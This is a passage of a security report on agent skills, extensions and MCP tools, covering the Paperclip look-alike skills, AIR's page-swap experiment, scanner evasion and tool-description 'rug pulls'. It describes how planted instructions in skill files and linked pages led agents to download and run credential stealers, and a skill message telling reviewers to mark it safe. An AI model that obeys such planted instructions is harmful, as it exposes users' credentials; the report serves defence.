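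It is unclear whether VS Code keeps extensions as separate as its documentation on secrets suggests. Liu and colleagues write that each extension runs in its own process. But the code-analysis company Sonar describes a single extension host process that runs both built-in and third-party extensions, and Microsoft's *Extension Host* distinguishes hosts by where they run (on the computer, in a browser or on a remote machine) and doesn't mention one per extension. If extensions share a process, a malicious one may be able to tamper with the code that tracks which extension is requesting a secret, and SecretStorage would then protect keys less well against a deliberate attack than against casual snooping.

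None of these stores would have protected the JetBrains users. The plugins had each key in memory before anything saved it.

### Browser extensions

Browsers come closer to a real permission system because they limit an extension to the sites it has declared. Each extension also has its own identity and storage, so one extension cannot directly read a key that another has saved.

Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Maliciousness* that developers of phone apps and browser extensions usually err by asking for too much, because their software cannot use a permission it did not request. An extension that is given access to every website when it is installed can later start reading login pages without requesting anything new. If an update needs more permissions, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees. Otherwise, Chrome installs the update without asking, which is how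 the malicious version of the Trust Wallet extension reached users in December 2025.

Site permissions also do little to restrict where an extension sends data. They control which pages it can read, but its background code can usually send data to any server that will accept it. A browser extension that summarised articles with the user's own OpenAI key could therefore steal that key the same way the JetBrains plugins did.

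### What "allowed-tools" does in an agent skill

A skill's author can add a field called "allowed-tools" to the top of its instruction file, listing tools for tasks such as reading files or running commands. Agent Skills' *Specification*, which defines the format, describes these tools as "pre-approved to run". It does not say that the skill is limited to them, although the field's name suggests it is. It also calls the field experimental and warns that agents may support it differently.

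According to Anthropic, the field lets Claude Code use the listed tools without asking during the turn in which the skill runs, while every other tool remains available under the user's normal settings. If the weather skill lists only file reading, Claude can still run commands for it, but may have to ask the developer first. If the skill's author also lists command running, Claude can run commands without asking her. The approval ends when she sends her next message and returns whenever the skill runs again.

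Another field, "disallowed-tools", does remove tools for the turn. The skill's author also writes this field, so it protects against a model's mistakes but not against a dishonest author.

Anthropic's documentation now describes a more permissive rule for pre-approvals. According to the May 2026 version, a skill stored in a project's folder received its pre-approvals only after the user accepted a dialog trusting that folder. According to the current version, Claude Code applies them even in an automated run in a folder the user has never trusted, and Anthropic advises people to read the field before they run Claude Code there. Other hosts may treat the field differently. Li and colleagues found that Anthropic's own Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, does not read it.

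In July and August 2026, Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skills from SkillsMP and ClawHub, using a language model to read each skill's files and list what the skill could do. About 13% showed signs of access to credentials, and 397 skills combined that with network access. Yet of the 6,061 skills whose headers the researchers could parse, only 770 listed any tools.

| What the 770 lists contained | Skills | Share |
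|---|---|---|
| Less than the skill could do | 300 | 39% |
| More than the skill could do | 147 | 19% |
| Too little in one respect and too much in another | 157 | 20% |
| A match | 166 | 22% |

Pandey and colleagues emphasise the 457 lists (59%) that leave something out, but the 304 that name too much are more worrying, because each switches off a prompt for something the skill does not need. Omissions are less serious because the format does not require a complete list, and an author who lists one tool may want the agent to ask about the rest. The scanner belongs to Metano Labs, where three of the paper's authors work, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it.

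The field also has no term for reading a credential, so an author cannot use it to declare that the weather skill needs only the weather key, and a host cannot hold the author to that limit. *SkillGuard* (2026) proposes a fuller list in which each entry names a capability, sets whether the host allows it, refuses it or asks, and can restrict it to certain folders. A host that enforced this list could let the weather skill read its own key file but not the cloud credentials.

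### Sandboxes with lists of files and addresses

A sandbox can enforce such limits regardless of what a program's author has declared, and those limits still apply after an update. If the 15 JetBrains plugins had run in a sandbox that allowed connections only to the model providers' addresses, they could not have sent the keys to the attacker's server.

Sandboxes tend to have gaps. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that the editor's sandbox for agents covers supported processes, not every tool, and that the folders and credentials of developer tools can extend access beyond the project. It also notes that VS Code's approval step for edits to sensitive files does not stop anything from reading them.

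A sandbox also protects less when skills share it. If the developer runs the weather skill alongside a skill that publishes her company's website, the sandbox has to contain the cloud credentials, and both skills can read them. To keep the two apart, she would need a separate sandbox for each, which is more work than most people will do to run a weather skill.

### Whether people read permission prompts

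Much of this depends on users giving sensible answers. The best-known evidence comes from *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012), which surveyed 308 Android phone users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

At the time, Android phones showed a single list of permissions at installation. They now request permission when an app first needs something sensitive, which makes the request easier to connect to a task. Coding agents also prompt users at the moment of use, but can do so far more often than phones. Pandey and colleagues cite research showing that people get used to security warnings, and doubt that repeated warnings at installation would be enough.

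Answering such a prompt properly takes work. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions* tells users to check that each command fits their task and contains no unexpected options, that every file path leads where it should, even through links, and that any network request is necessary. A developer might do this carefully for the first few requests of the morning but is probably just clicking yes by the fortieth. The phone study doesn't show how quickly this happens with coding agents, whose users are mostly programmers and may understand the questions better.

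### Defaults set by the host or the employer

Many security engineers reply that what users click matters less than the rules the host program and the employer set in advance. Claude Code already works partly this way. On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, it starts sessions in "auto mode", in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews actions. Whether that is safer depends on the classifier, but its reviews don't become less careful through fatigue, as a user's can after repeated requests.

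Employers can distribute permission rules to all their developers, as Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes, and one of Anthropic's settings makes Claude Code ignore "allowed-tools" in personal and project skills. Microsoft lets organisations decide which VS Code extensions their staff may install. The JetBrains case gives some support to such controls, because a company that allowed only plugins it had chosen would probably have kept out the 15 little-known AI assistants, even if nobody there had noticed the stolen keys. JetBrains also disabled the plugins remotely, including for users who never read its warning, provided they restarted their editors.

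An approved list helps less when an attacker changes something already on it. On 29 October 2026, the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, served an altered copy of Anthropic's official Claude Code extension for about eleven hours. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that up to 5,000 developers were exposed. The attacker used a stolen credential to put the copy directly into the storage that served the marketplace's downloads. According to *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (The Hacker News, 2026), the altered extension sent out details about the computer and added an SSH key that could let the attacker log in later.

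A cautious employer could reasonably have approved that extension, and a developer could reasonably have said yes when asked whether she trusted Anthropic. To catch the change, the editor would have needed to check the file against a content hash or signature that the attacker could not also replace.

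## The Paperclip look-alike skills of July 2026: clean at first, then changed

The attacker in the Cursor breach altered an extension that developers already trusted. In July 2026, someone using the GitHub account karli-paperclip instead published harmless copies of real agent skills and changed them a few days later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign, which imitated Paperclip, a tool for managing teams of AI agents, and Browser Use, which lets an agent operate a web browser. The altered Paperclip skills stayed for 22 days on skills.sh, a skill directory run by the cloud company Vercel, whereas researchers spotted two Python packages by the same attacker within hours.

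### From clean copy to malware in nine days

On 2 July the attacker created a GitHub organisation called getpaperclipai, a near match for the real paperclipai, and copied Paperclip's entire source code into it, including the project's skills. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* explains that anyone can put a skill in a public repository, and skills.sh lists it once people install it. The first recorded installs date from 5 July, when one skill already had 2,264. The skill files were still identical to the originals.

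On 6 July the attacker added malicious code to the copied program but did not change the skills. When Paperclip handled certain routine requests, the code downloaded and started another program. It could affect only people who ran Paperclip from the attacker's copy. A reviewer who looked only at the skill documents would still have found nothing wrong.

The skills themselves changed on 11 July, when the attacker added the same setup document in seven places. An archived page from that day shows them eighth on skills.sh's list of trending skills. On 30 July the attacker added another trigger, which started the download automatically when someone installed Paperclip from the copied source.

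Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, noticed the skills late on 1 August while testing a large batch for a conference talk. Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories on 2 August, within 12 hours of hearing about them.

### An ordinary main file and a harmful setup document

An agent usually loads a skill's main instruction file first and opens the other documents only when a task requires them, which saves room in the context window. The attacker used this to keep the harmful instruction out of the file that people were most likely to read.

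One of the skills, paperclip-board, helps a user manage a team of agents through conversation. Its main file closely followed the original but had an extra paragraph of instructions for when Paperclip was missing or not running. The agent was to read the setup document first, and to run Paperclip from the attacker's repository instead of installing the official package. The setup document looked like normal installation steps, but one step had the agent fetch encoded text from the attacker's server with certificate checks switched off, decode it, run it and delete it.

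The planning and agent-management skills also referred agents to the main Paperclip skill, which pointed to the setup document. An agent could therefore start from a harmless-looking file and reach the malware two documents later.

The usual advice to read a skill before installing it would have helped only a little. skills.sh encourages users to review the main file, but that file contained no malware, only a recommendation to use a particular repository. Claude Code Marketplaces' *Paperclip Board*, a page about the look-alike in a separate directory, describes the skill as focused on managing agents, "not installation". Someone who noticed the extra paragraph and opened the setup document would have had a much better chance of spotting the attack, because few legitimate installation guides include commands to ignore certificates and run encoded text.

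The condition in that paragraph also limited the damage, because the agent had little reason to open the setup document if the user already had the genuine Paperclip running. Some people therefore probably installed an altered skill without ever running the malware.

### The credentials it looked for

The downloaded program checked a fixed list of files, 127 on a Mac or Linux machine and 108 on Windows. The list covered most of what a software developer keeps in plain files:

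- SSH keys and the tokens for Git and GitHub
- credentials for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds
- publishing credentials for package registries such as npm and PyPI
- database passwords
- settings for tools that deploy and run software, such as Docker, Kubernetes and Terraform
- shell profiles and the environment files in which projects often keep API keys

The developer in the weather example would have lost her cloud and code-hosting credentials, and her weather key if she kept it in a project's environment file.

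The list didn't include browser profiles or operating-system credential stores, so this version would have missed a key stored only in the Mac's Keychain. That protection was temporary because the agent fetched the program from the attacker's server each time it followed the setup step. The attacker could replace the program without changing the skill, which is one of the four ways trusted code can change.

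### Who received the altered files

A user who installed a skill on 6 July did not automatically receive the malicious version on 11 July. According to Vercel's *skills*, the installer's documentation, the installer saves skills on the user's machine and replaces them only when someone runs its update command. Mintlify's *Update system*, a guide to the same installer, explains that the command compares a content hash of each saved skill folder with the current one on GitHub, lists the skills that differ, asks for confirmation and downloads them again. In the guide's example, the confirmation prompt names the skill but does not show what has changed.

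The installer thus uses the hash to find new versions and accepts whatever it finds, whereas pinning would use it to refuse them.

The scope of the installer's update command varies between versions. According to Mintlify, it covered only skills that a user had installed for all projects, while Vercel's later documentation includes skills saved in a single project. Neither source describes automatic updates. Vercel's installer can also run a skill without installing it, by copying the current files to a temporary folder. Anyone who ran one of the look-alike skills this way after it was changed would have received the altered files immediately.

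| What a user did | What the user received |
|---|---|
| Installed before 11 July and never updated | Clean skill documents |
| Installed before 11 July and ran the update command after the change | Altered documents, through the update |
| Installed for the first time after the change | Altered documents from the start |
| Ran a skill after the change without installing it | Altered documents for that session |
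| Ran Paperclip from the attacker's copy after 6 July | Malicious code in the program itself, whatever the skill documents contained |

The listing's change therefore reached new users directly, but earlier users only if they updated. In either case, the agent had to follow the setup steps before anything could steal a credential. Zenity Labs makes the same distinction, advising people to treat a machine as compromised if the malware ran and to investigate if the skill was only installed.

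### What the 1.7 million installs count

The skills had a combined install count of more than 1.7 million by the time Zenity Labs found them. Zenity Labs warns that this is not the number of people who installed them. Press coverage repeated the warning, although TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* put the figure next to the word "victims" in its headline.

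Much of the 1.7 million total comes from counting the same event several times. The six main skills had nearly equal counts, close to 300,000 each, as one would expect if people or scripts usually installed all six together. In that case, the total represents about 283,000 installations of the set.

Nobody can tell from the published counts how many people that represents. According to skills.sh's *Privacy*, the directory uses a short fingerprint of the user's connection to avoid counting the same install twice within an hour, then discards it. Someone who installs the skill again the next day is counted again. The figure also omits installs by users who turn off reporting and installs on automated build systems, where the installer turns it off by itself. Those systems were among the attacker's targets.

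The total includes installs made while the skills were still clean, but these were probably a small part of it. On 17 July, six days after the change, Claude Code Marketplaces showed 58,400 installs for paperclip-board, about a fifth of its eventual count. By 21 July the number on skills.sh was 130,500, still less than half. The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that the attackers waited for downloads to accumulate before changing the skills. This gives too much weight to the clean period, which lasted only six days after the first recorded installs. Most of the counted installs came later.

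Many of those installs may not have been real. On 8 July, skills.sh's *paperclip-board* (2026), the listing for the genuine skill, showed 73,000 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, and 22 installs in just over three weeks. The look-alike's listing on skills.sh had three stars on 21 July, and it must have gained roughly 14,000 installs a day over the next eleven days. Paperclip comes with its skills, so users may rarely install them separately, and 22 is a poor measure of interest in the genuine version. But it's hard to explain why so many people would have installed a little-known copy.

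Vercel had seen people inflate install counts within days of launching the directory. It responded with an AI agent that looks for suspicious patterns, such as a new skill from an unknown repository entering the top ten without any public discussion. The Paperclip look-alikes reached number eight on the trending list nine days after their repository appeared. Zenity Labs does not accuse the attacker of faking installs, and Vercel has published no analysis of these counts, so inflation is a plausible but unproven explanation for the ranking.

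If the install count is inflated, there were fewer victims, perhaps far fewer. Zenity's marketing has been less careful about this than its researchers. A Zenity product page describes a malicious skill, possibly from another campaign, that had more than 250,000 installs, and its heading calls these 250,000 "machines".

### Install counts as a reason to trust a skill

Faking installs is worthwhile because both people and agents use install counts to choose skills. In *find-skills*, a skill that helps agents find other skills, Vercel instructs agents to prefer skills with at least 1,000 installs and to be cautious with any under 100. It is among the most popular skills, with 2.5 million installs according to Claude Code Marketplaces. Another copy of these instructions, codaone's *find skills*, adds a warning to be sceptical of repositories with fewer than 100 stars.

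The paperclip-board look-alike had more than a hundred times the installs required but failed the star test, while the genuine skill had too few installs but easily passed on stars. An agent that gave more weight to installs would have recommended the malicious copy over the original.

The star test worked better here, but people can buy stars too, and the TrojanPony attacker put malware into a popular, genuine repository. The look-alike's own listing had a stronger clue, a label identifying the skill as originally from paperclipai/paperclip. A user who followed that label would have reached the genuine project. Installer software could use such labels to warn users automatically when a skill is a copy and offer them the original.

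Better counting would also help. OpenClaw's registry, ClawHub, separates current installs from all-time installs, which makes it easier to see whether people keep a skill. An attacker who controls enough machines or addresses could still inflate both numbers. Even an accurate count only shows that many people chose a skill, and most of them probably hadn't read it. Those who chose one of the look-alikes before 11 July also did so when its files were different.

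### Hours on PyPI, three weeks on skills.sh

While the skills were trending, the attacker also tried PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The first package, browser-use-headless, appeared on 13 July. It was a working copy of a real browser tool with an added block of code that collected credential files and environment variables as soon as a program loaded the package. About 90 blank lines separated this block from the legitimate code. A companion skill told agents to install the package.

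The second, paperclip-ai, followed on 20 July. This time the public source code was a harmless decoy. The attacker had built the malicious files separately and uploaded them by hand to the project's release page. An automated job then transferred them from there to PyPI.

| | browser-use-headless | paperclip-ai | Paperclip skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious version appeared | 13 July | 20 July | 11 July |
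| Time until discovery | Under two hours | Under one hour | About 21 days |
| Reported by | Amazon Inspector and Kamil Mańkowski | Kamil Mańkowski | Zenity Labs |
| Location of the credential-stealing code | In the package | In the package | On the attacker's server |

The 22 days on skills.sh are counted until removal, so the fair comparison is with the 21 days until discovery on PyPI. Discovery may not have ended the danger on PyPI immediately, since both packages recorded downloads until 26 July, though some of those may have come from researchers and automated mirrors. Waiting a few days before installing anything new would have given users time to hear about both packages, but it would not have protected them from the skills.

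Automated analysis helps explain the speed on PyPI. Amazon Inspector, a scanning service, and Mańkowski, an independent researcher, both look for malicious packages there and publish what they find. But skills.sh also had automated analysis. In February, Vercel wrote that Claude reviews every skill that users install and reviews it again when its content hash changes. The review flags skills that decode and run encoded text, as the setup document told agents to do. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, also audit the skills, and the site hides from its rankings any skill they flag as malicious.

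It is not publicly known why none of this stopped the look-alikes. The second review may not have run, or Claude may have accepted the step because the document presented it as normal setup. Vercel's rules are stricter about unexplained commands that download and run code, and this command came with an explanation. The directory, skills.sh, also excludes a skill entirely only if it fails every partner's audit. The evidence shows that some scanning took place, but not which check failed.

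A second possible reason is that skills are written largely in ordinary language, which is harder to scan than code. Zenity argues that the most dangerous skills look harmless to a language model that only reads them, and recommends running each skill in a sandbox with fake credentials. Zenity has an interest in the argument because it sells such protection and offers a free tool that runs skills this way, but the method did work here. A sandbox without Paperclip also meets the condition for opening the setup document.

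Still, ordinary language explains only part of the failure. The persuasive text around the harmful step may have misled a model, but the step itself was a command that a simple rule could have found. The location of the credential-stealing code may have mattered more. Each Python package contained a long list of credential files next to code that sent their contents away, so a scanner could recognise the theft without running anything. The skills contained only the instruction to download such code.

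The clearest missed opportunity to detect the campaign was in shared malware reports. On 13 July, OSV's *MAL-2026-10484* (2026), the public record for the first package, listed the attacker's domain, where the setup document had been sending agents since 11 July. Anyone who searched the text of the skills on skills.sh for domains listed in OSV's database could have found the campaign 20 days before its removal. A week later, the record for the second package, which Hacktron's *paperclip-ai @0.1.1* (2026) reproduces, linked that package to the same campaign.

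Both records, however, describe Python packages, and companies that use such records mostly do so to check packages. Amazon shares its findings through the same public collection. In May 2026, AWS listed 188,538 malicious packages on npm, the JavaScript registry, and 12 on PyPI, and its totals included no registry of skills. Shared reporting cannot explain how researchers found the first package, because the record did not exist yet. But its focus on packages is the best-supported explanation for why the skills remained available after 13 July, when the information needed to find them was already public. Two packages and one family of skills are too few to show that PyPI is generally faster.

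Users had no obvious way to report the skills either. The skills.sh *Frequently Asked Questions* tells anyone with a problem to open an issue in the skill's own repository, which belonged to the attacker. The site does accept reports through its contact page.

### What stayed behind after removal

Vercel and GitHub acted quickly once they knew, but they removed only the listings and repositories. JetBrains, by contrast, could disable malicious plugins inside each user's editor. The skills.sh installer has no documented way to do this, so people who had installed the altered skills had to delete them by hand. Running the update command would not have helped because, according to Mintlify, the installer skips a skill whose repository no longer exists and leaves the saved copy in place.

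A remaining copy could still be dangerous. GitHub deleted the attacker's repository, so the instructions to use it stopped working, but the setup step downloaded the stealer from the attacker's own server, which neither company controlled. Other directories had also repeated the listing, and vibeindex's *paperclip board* still offered it on 29 July. Zenity Labs warns that the instructions may survive in other people's repositories.

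According to the OSV record for browser-use-headless, the attacker quickly tested whether stolen credentials worked. Anyone who cannot rule out that the malware ran therefore needs to replace the exposed credentials as well as delete the skill.

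## The landing-page skill experiment of June 2026: instructions changed outside the package

The Paperclip attacker had to edit the skills' own files, so anyone who compared the old and new versions could have seen the change. A few weeks earlier, the security firm AIR had shown that an attacker can change a skill's instructions without editing its files. It published a harmless skill that sent agents to a web page for setup instructions, waited for people to install it, and then rewrote the page. AIR reported the experiment on 22 June 2026 and said it had reached about 26,000 agents.

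### A harmless skill with one wrong link

*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) reconstructs the case from AIR's report and GitHub records. The skill, brand-landingpage, offered to interview users about their brand and build a web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR's researchers said they needed less than an hour to prepare the experiment, though Hoppe thought the skill looked like the work of a capable author.

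The skill's instructions told the agent to get Stitch working before the interview. It had to consult the documentation for Stitch's software kit, treat it as the "ground truth", install the kit if it was missing, and make sure the user had an API key. The instructions also told it to handle the details without bothering the user and never display the key. Hoppe points out that an honest author would write much the same guide for a new tool. The only thing wrong was the documentation link at the end of the file, which led to a site that AIR controlled and that had Stitch's name in its address.

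At first, the link took agents to the real documentation. The Hacker News reports that once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

A real attacker's script could have read anything the agent could read. Even a marketer with no cloud credentials might have had a key stolen, because setup included creating a key for Stitch and saving it where programs on her laptop could read it.

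### Why the skill's hash stayed the same

AIR's skill folder contained the page's address but not its text, so the folder's content hash was the same before and after the swap. Pinning would have kept every user on the reviewed version, but that version fetched the new instructions. Vercel says skills.sh reviews a skill again when its hash changes, so the swap would not have triggered a second review.

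Users did not have to update anything either. AIR's new page could reach anyone whose agent repeated the setup step, which included checking the documentation to see whether the kit was current. Someone who had set up Stitch safely before the swap could therefore have received the altered instructions the next time she used the skill. The altered Paperclip skills, by contrast, reached earlier users only if they ran the update command.

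Changing a web page also leaves less evidence than changing code in a public repository, which normally keeps a history of edits. ESET's *Security in AI agent platforms* warns that a developer can turn a helpful skill malicious for a day and switch it back before anyone notices. If the change was made on a website, the owner can restore the old text, and only someone who saved a copy can prove the change.

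Someone other than the skill's author may change the page. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes research from August 2026 that found references to unclaimed names on 120 domains, in files that websites publish to guide AI models. An attacker who claimed one of those names could supply instructions to agents that started from a legitimate site.

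### What others could confirm

AIR wanted its skill to have two common signs of trustworthiness, GitHub stars and a clean scan. To get the stars, it submitted the skill to a repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and the skill appeared under the repository's star count, although users had given those stars to the whole collection. AIR also ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers, who were less likely than programmers to inspect an instruction file.

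Outsiders can check part of this. Hoppe found the submission, its review and the skill on GitHub, where the file was still available on 23 September, three months after AIR's report. Anyone who opens it can see that it contains no malicious code.

AIR is the only source for the figure of 26,000 agents, and for the claims that some belonged to corporate accounts and that AIR could have taken full control of all of them. AIR counted agents by the emails the script sent back, so the figure should exclude people who installed the skill but never ran the setup. That makes it a better kind of measure than the Paperclip install counts, although the same person could appear more than once if AIR did not remove duplicates.

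AIR also had a commercial reason to prefer a large number. It was launching a managed marketplace for skills, which it promoted at the end of its report. *Partnering with Air*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, describes Niv Hoffman, who co-wrote the report, as one of the two people building the company. The size of the audience matters for judging how well the advertisement worked, but the scanners would have the same weakness if AIR had reached only a few hundred agents.

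### What each kind of scanner looks at

AIR ran the skill through scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into skills.sh, and all of them marked it safe. Skill scanners use three main methods, and many products combine them.

| Method | What it examines | What it tends to miss | What AIR's skill gave it to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature matching | Whether files match known malware or a list of suspicious patterns | New malware, and harmful requests in ordinary wording | Normal setup steps and documentation links |
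| Program analysis | How code moves data, for example from a credential file to a network connection | Unsupported languages and file types, and instructions written in prose | No harmful code |
| Language-model review | What the instructions and code would lead an agent to do | Harmful steps with a convincing explanation | A sensible request to read the manual |

Language models can find problems that the older methods overlook. Google Cloud describes a settings file that would have led a code editor to download and run a program when someone opened a project. Code Insight, a language-model reviewer in Google's malware-scanning service VirusTotal, flagged the file because of what its settings implied. A human analyst then confirmed that it was malicious.

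None of the scanners in AIR's test evaluated the page behind the link. If they had opened it before the swap, they would have found Google's real documentation. Running the skill in a sandbox, as Zenity recommends, would also have looked harmless then. To catch the swap, a scanner would have to check the page each time an agent was about to use it, and a dishonest site operator could still show the scanner a different page from the one shown to the agent.

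A scanner can instead warn whenever a skill depends on outside pages. In skills.sh's *stitch-ideate* (2026), an audit of another design skill, Snyk gives a medium-risk warning because the skill reads competitors' websites and uses them to make design decisions. The warning is accurate, but any skill that browses the web could receive it, so it doesn't help users tell dangerous skills from useful ones.

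### The Trail of Bits test and the problem of false alarms

Scanners also miss harmful material inside a package, as Trail of Bits had shown on skills.sh about three weeks before AIR's report. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* describes the four malicious test skills and reports that the researchers got past ClawHub's detector and Cisco's scanner as well. Some of the skills put the harmful part where a scanner did not check or after the point where it stopped reading. Another presented it as routine company configuration, and the language models treated it as such. The researchers could also rerun a scanner as often as they liked, adjusting a skill until it passed.

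Better scanners could fix some of these failures. Trail of Bits contributed a stricter mode to Cisco's scanner. This mode rejects files the scanner cannot read, which would stop one of the four skills. But a scanner that reads only the package could not have detected AIR's skill before the swap, because the package contained nothing harmful.

Stricter scanning also blocks more legitimate skills. Anthropic's own skills for Microsoft Office files include a script that loads extra code into another program to get around a sandbox restriction. Trail of Bits considered this about as suspicious as anything a skill could do, though the script probably has a legitimate purpose. Cisco's language-model check rated the problem as low severity based on the explanation in the file. If a scanner relies on such explanations, an attacker can get past it by writing a convincing one, but ignoring them may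 cause it to reject Anthropic's skills.

False alarms were common in a small test by Workloft, a company that runs its own group of agents. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran NVIDIA's scanner, with its language-model option turned off, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. The scanner produced 276 high or critical findings. Alfred and Bob read them all and found no malware. Seven findings were accurate, including four about two older skills that told an agent to read a credentials file directly. The other 269 were false alarms.

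The same scanner blocked nine of ten malicious skills that they had written as a test. This is encouraging, but ten home-made examples are too few to show how it would handle real attackers. *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) reports that almost all of the 15 skills flagged in an earlier Workloft test were official plugins. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that seven major scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined flags, so a second scanner often flags different skills instead of confirming the first scanner's results.

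### What scanning does catch

The case for scanners is that much malware is careless or copied, and simple automated checks can remove it before anyone installs it. Penligent, a security company's blog, acknowledges that a clean scan cannot rule out harmful instructions in ordinary language, but argues that scanning is still useful against skills that contain a password stealer, download a second program or open files where developers keep their keys.

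ClawHub had many such skills in early 2026. Tech Newsday's *Researcher uncovers large-scale malware campaign hidden in AI bot marketplace* (2026) reports that the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on the registry and found 341 malicious ones. Koi linked 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, one account had published more than 300 malicious skills under names such as "Yahoo Finance". When so many skills carry similar malware, recognising one can help a scanner find the rest.

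ClawHub responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill. ClawHub approves skills that seem harmless, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks those VirusTotal identifies as malicious. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* reports that ESET also analysed about 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and flagged more than 3,000 as malicious and around 25,000 as suspicious.

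Scanners do not catch all known malware. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the registry had not blocked. Two installed password stealers on Macs through the same kind of fake setup step that Koi had found in more than 300 skills. Another delivered a known stealer and contained 22 megabytes of filler, which made one file too large for many scanners to process. Another company had publicly identified that skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May and VirusTotal still rated it clean.

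Unit 42's five examples show that ClawHub missed attacks that researchers had already described publicly. Unit 42 doesn't say how many malicious skills the registry blocked during those months, so we can't tell from these examples what share got through.

One of the five, money-radar, worked much like AIR's experiment. It posed as a financial adviser, and each time someone used it, the agent first downloaded a list of about 60 products from an outside website. Under the skill's instructions, the agent always had to use the referral links on that list. The publisher could therefore change the agent's recommendations at any time by editing the list, without changing the installed skill. Money-radar was designed to earn commissions, but some of the early ClawHub campaigns used outside pages in a similar way to replace their malware, months before AIR demonstrated the method.

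Scanning for malicious code is not enough to catch malicious skills. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 skills submitted to the service, which classified 6,637 (18.5%) as malicious. About 62% of the malicious skills contained no malicious code and relied on instructions in plain language. The 18.5% share is probably not typical of skills in general, because the collection depends on what people and registries choose to submit.

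In most of the malicious skills, a person who read the files could see the harmful part, though it might look routine. Only 90 skills (1.4%) hid it, using long runs of blank lines, comments that web pages do not display, or invisible characters. One of these also contained a message telling automated reviewers that the skill had already passed an audit and that they should mark it safe. VirusTotal recommends reading the raw file to the end and removing invisible characters before scanning.

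VirusTotal's results support the usual advice to read a skill before installing it, but they cover only what it found in the submitted packages. A skill like AIR's would have looked clean until someone connected it to the altered page.

### Four remedies and what they cost

A registry could require authors to put all instructions inside the package. Reviewers could then read everything the agent was meant to follow, and pinning a version would also pin its instructions. But authors would have to publish a new version whenever the setup steps changed, and users could have outdated steps until it was reviewed. This would be a nuisance for a new tool such as Stitch's software kit. The rule would also have to cover the kit itself, since reviewed instructions to install "the latest version" can still bring in unreviewed code.

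ESET found that fewer than 1% of skills actively seek new instructions from unverified sources on the internet, which suggests that banning the practice would affect few authors. But a ban would probably affect more authors than that figure implies, because many legitimate skills link to ordinary documentation, as AIR's skill appeared to do.

Another option is to block connections to addresses that a skill has not declared. Unit 42 similarly advises companies to compare a skill's connections with its documentation. As with the JetBrains plugins, a list of declared addresses does not help if the skill's author writes it, and AIR's file openly named its own site. Blocking undeclared addresses would barely restrict the weather skill, which needs only one service, but a skill that researches competitors' websites could hardly work that way.

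The skill could also include a hash of the outside page as it was when reviewers approved it. The host program, rather than the agent, would need to check the hash and withhold the page if it had changed, because an agent might skip a check that was only written in the instructions. This check would have stopped AIR's swap. To get the new page accepted, AIR would have had to change the hash in the package, which would have given reviewers a reason to review the skill again.

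A legitimate correction to the page, even a fixed typo, would also break the skill until the skill's author published a new hash. The method suits a fixed text, such as a numbered edition of a manual, but it cannot work for a weather forecast, which must be updated to be useful.

Trail of Bits prefers curated registries, in which an organisation chooses the skills its staff may use, pins their versions and controls who can add or update them. It publishes its own free collection. Curation would keep out most of the crude malware that spread widely on ClawHub, but users would have fewer skills to choose from and wait longer for updates, and someone would have to spend time reviewing skills.

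AIR's experiment supports the case for the kind of marketplace AIR sells, but it also shows how curation can fail. The skill needed the maintainers' approval to appear in the 156-skill repository, and they accepted it. To catch the problem, they would have had to check who owned the linked website as well as what the page said. Hoppe thinks neither a user nor an agent would notice the wrong address without already knowing where Google hosts Stitch. A curator could have found the correct address with a quick search.

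## Tools reached through the Model Context Protocol: what an approval covers

AIR could rewrite its skill's instructions because agents fetched them from a page that AIR controlled. Agents that use an MCP server fetch instructions from someone else by design. The server sends the agent a list of tools, with descriptions that the model uses to understand what each tool does. After a user has approved a tool, whoever controls the server can change its description, the program behind it, or both. Security writers call this a "rug pull".

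### How an agent learns what a server offers

The specification's page on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), uses a weather tool as its example. The client, the part of the agent's host program that communicates with servers, requests a list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name ("get_weather"), a description ("Get current weather information for a location") and a schema listing the inputs the tool accepts. The host gives this text to the model. When the developer asks about rain, the model chooses the tool and fills in a city. The client sends the call, and the server runs its code and returns a reply, which also goes to the model.

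The operator can change a tool's description, code and replies separately. A client can detect a new description because it receives the text, but it cannot see new code on someone else's machine. Replies are expected to vary, so a change in them is not suspicious in itself, but a reply can contain harmful instructions, as a description can.

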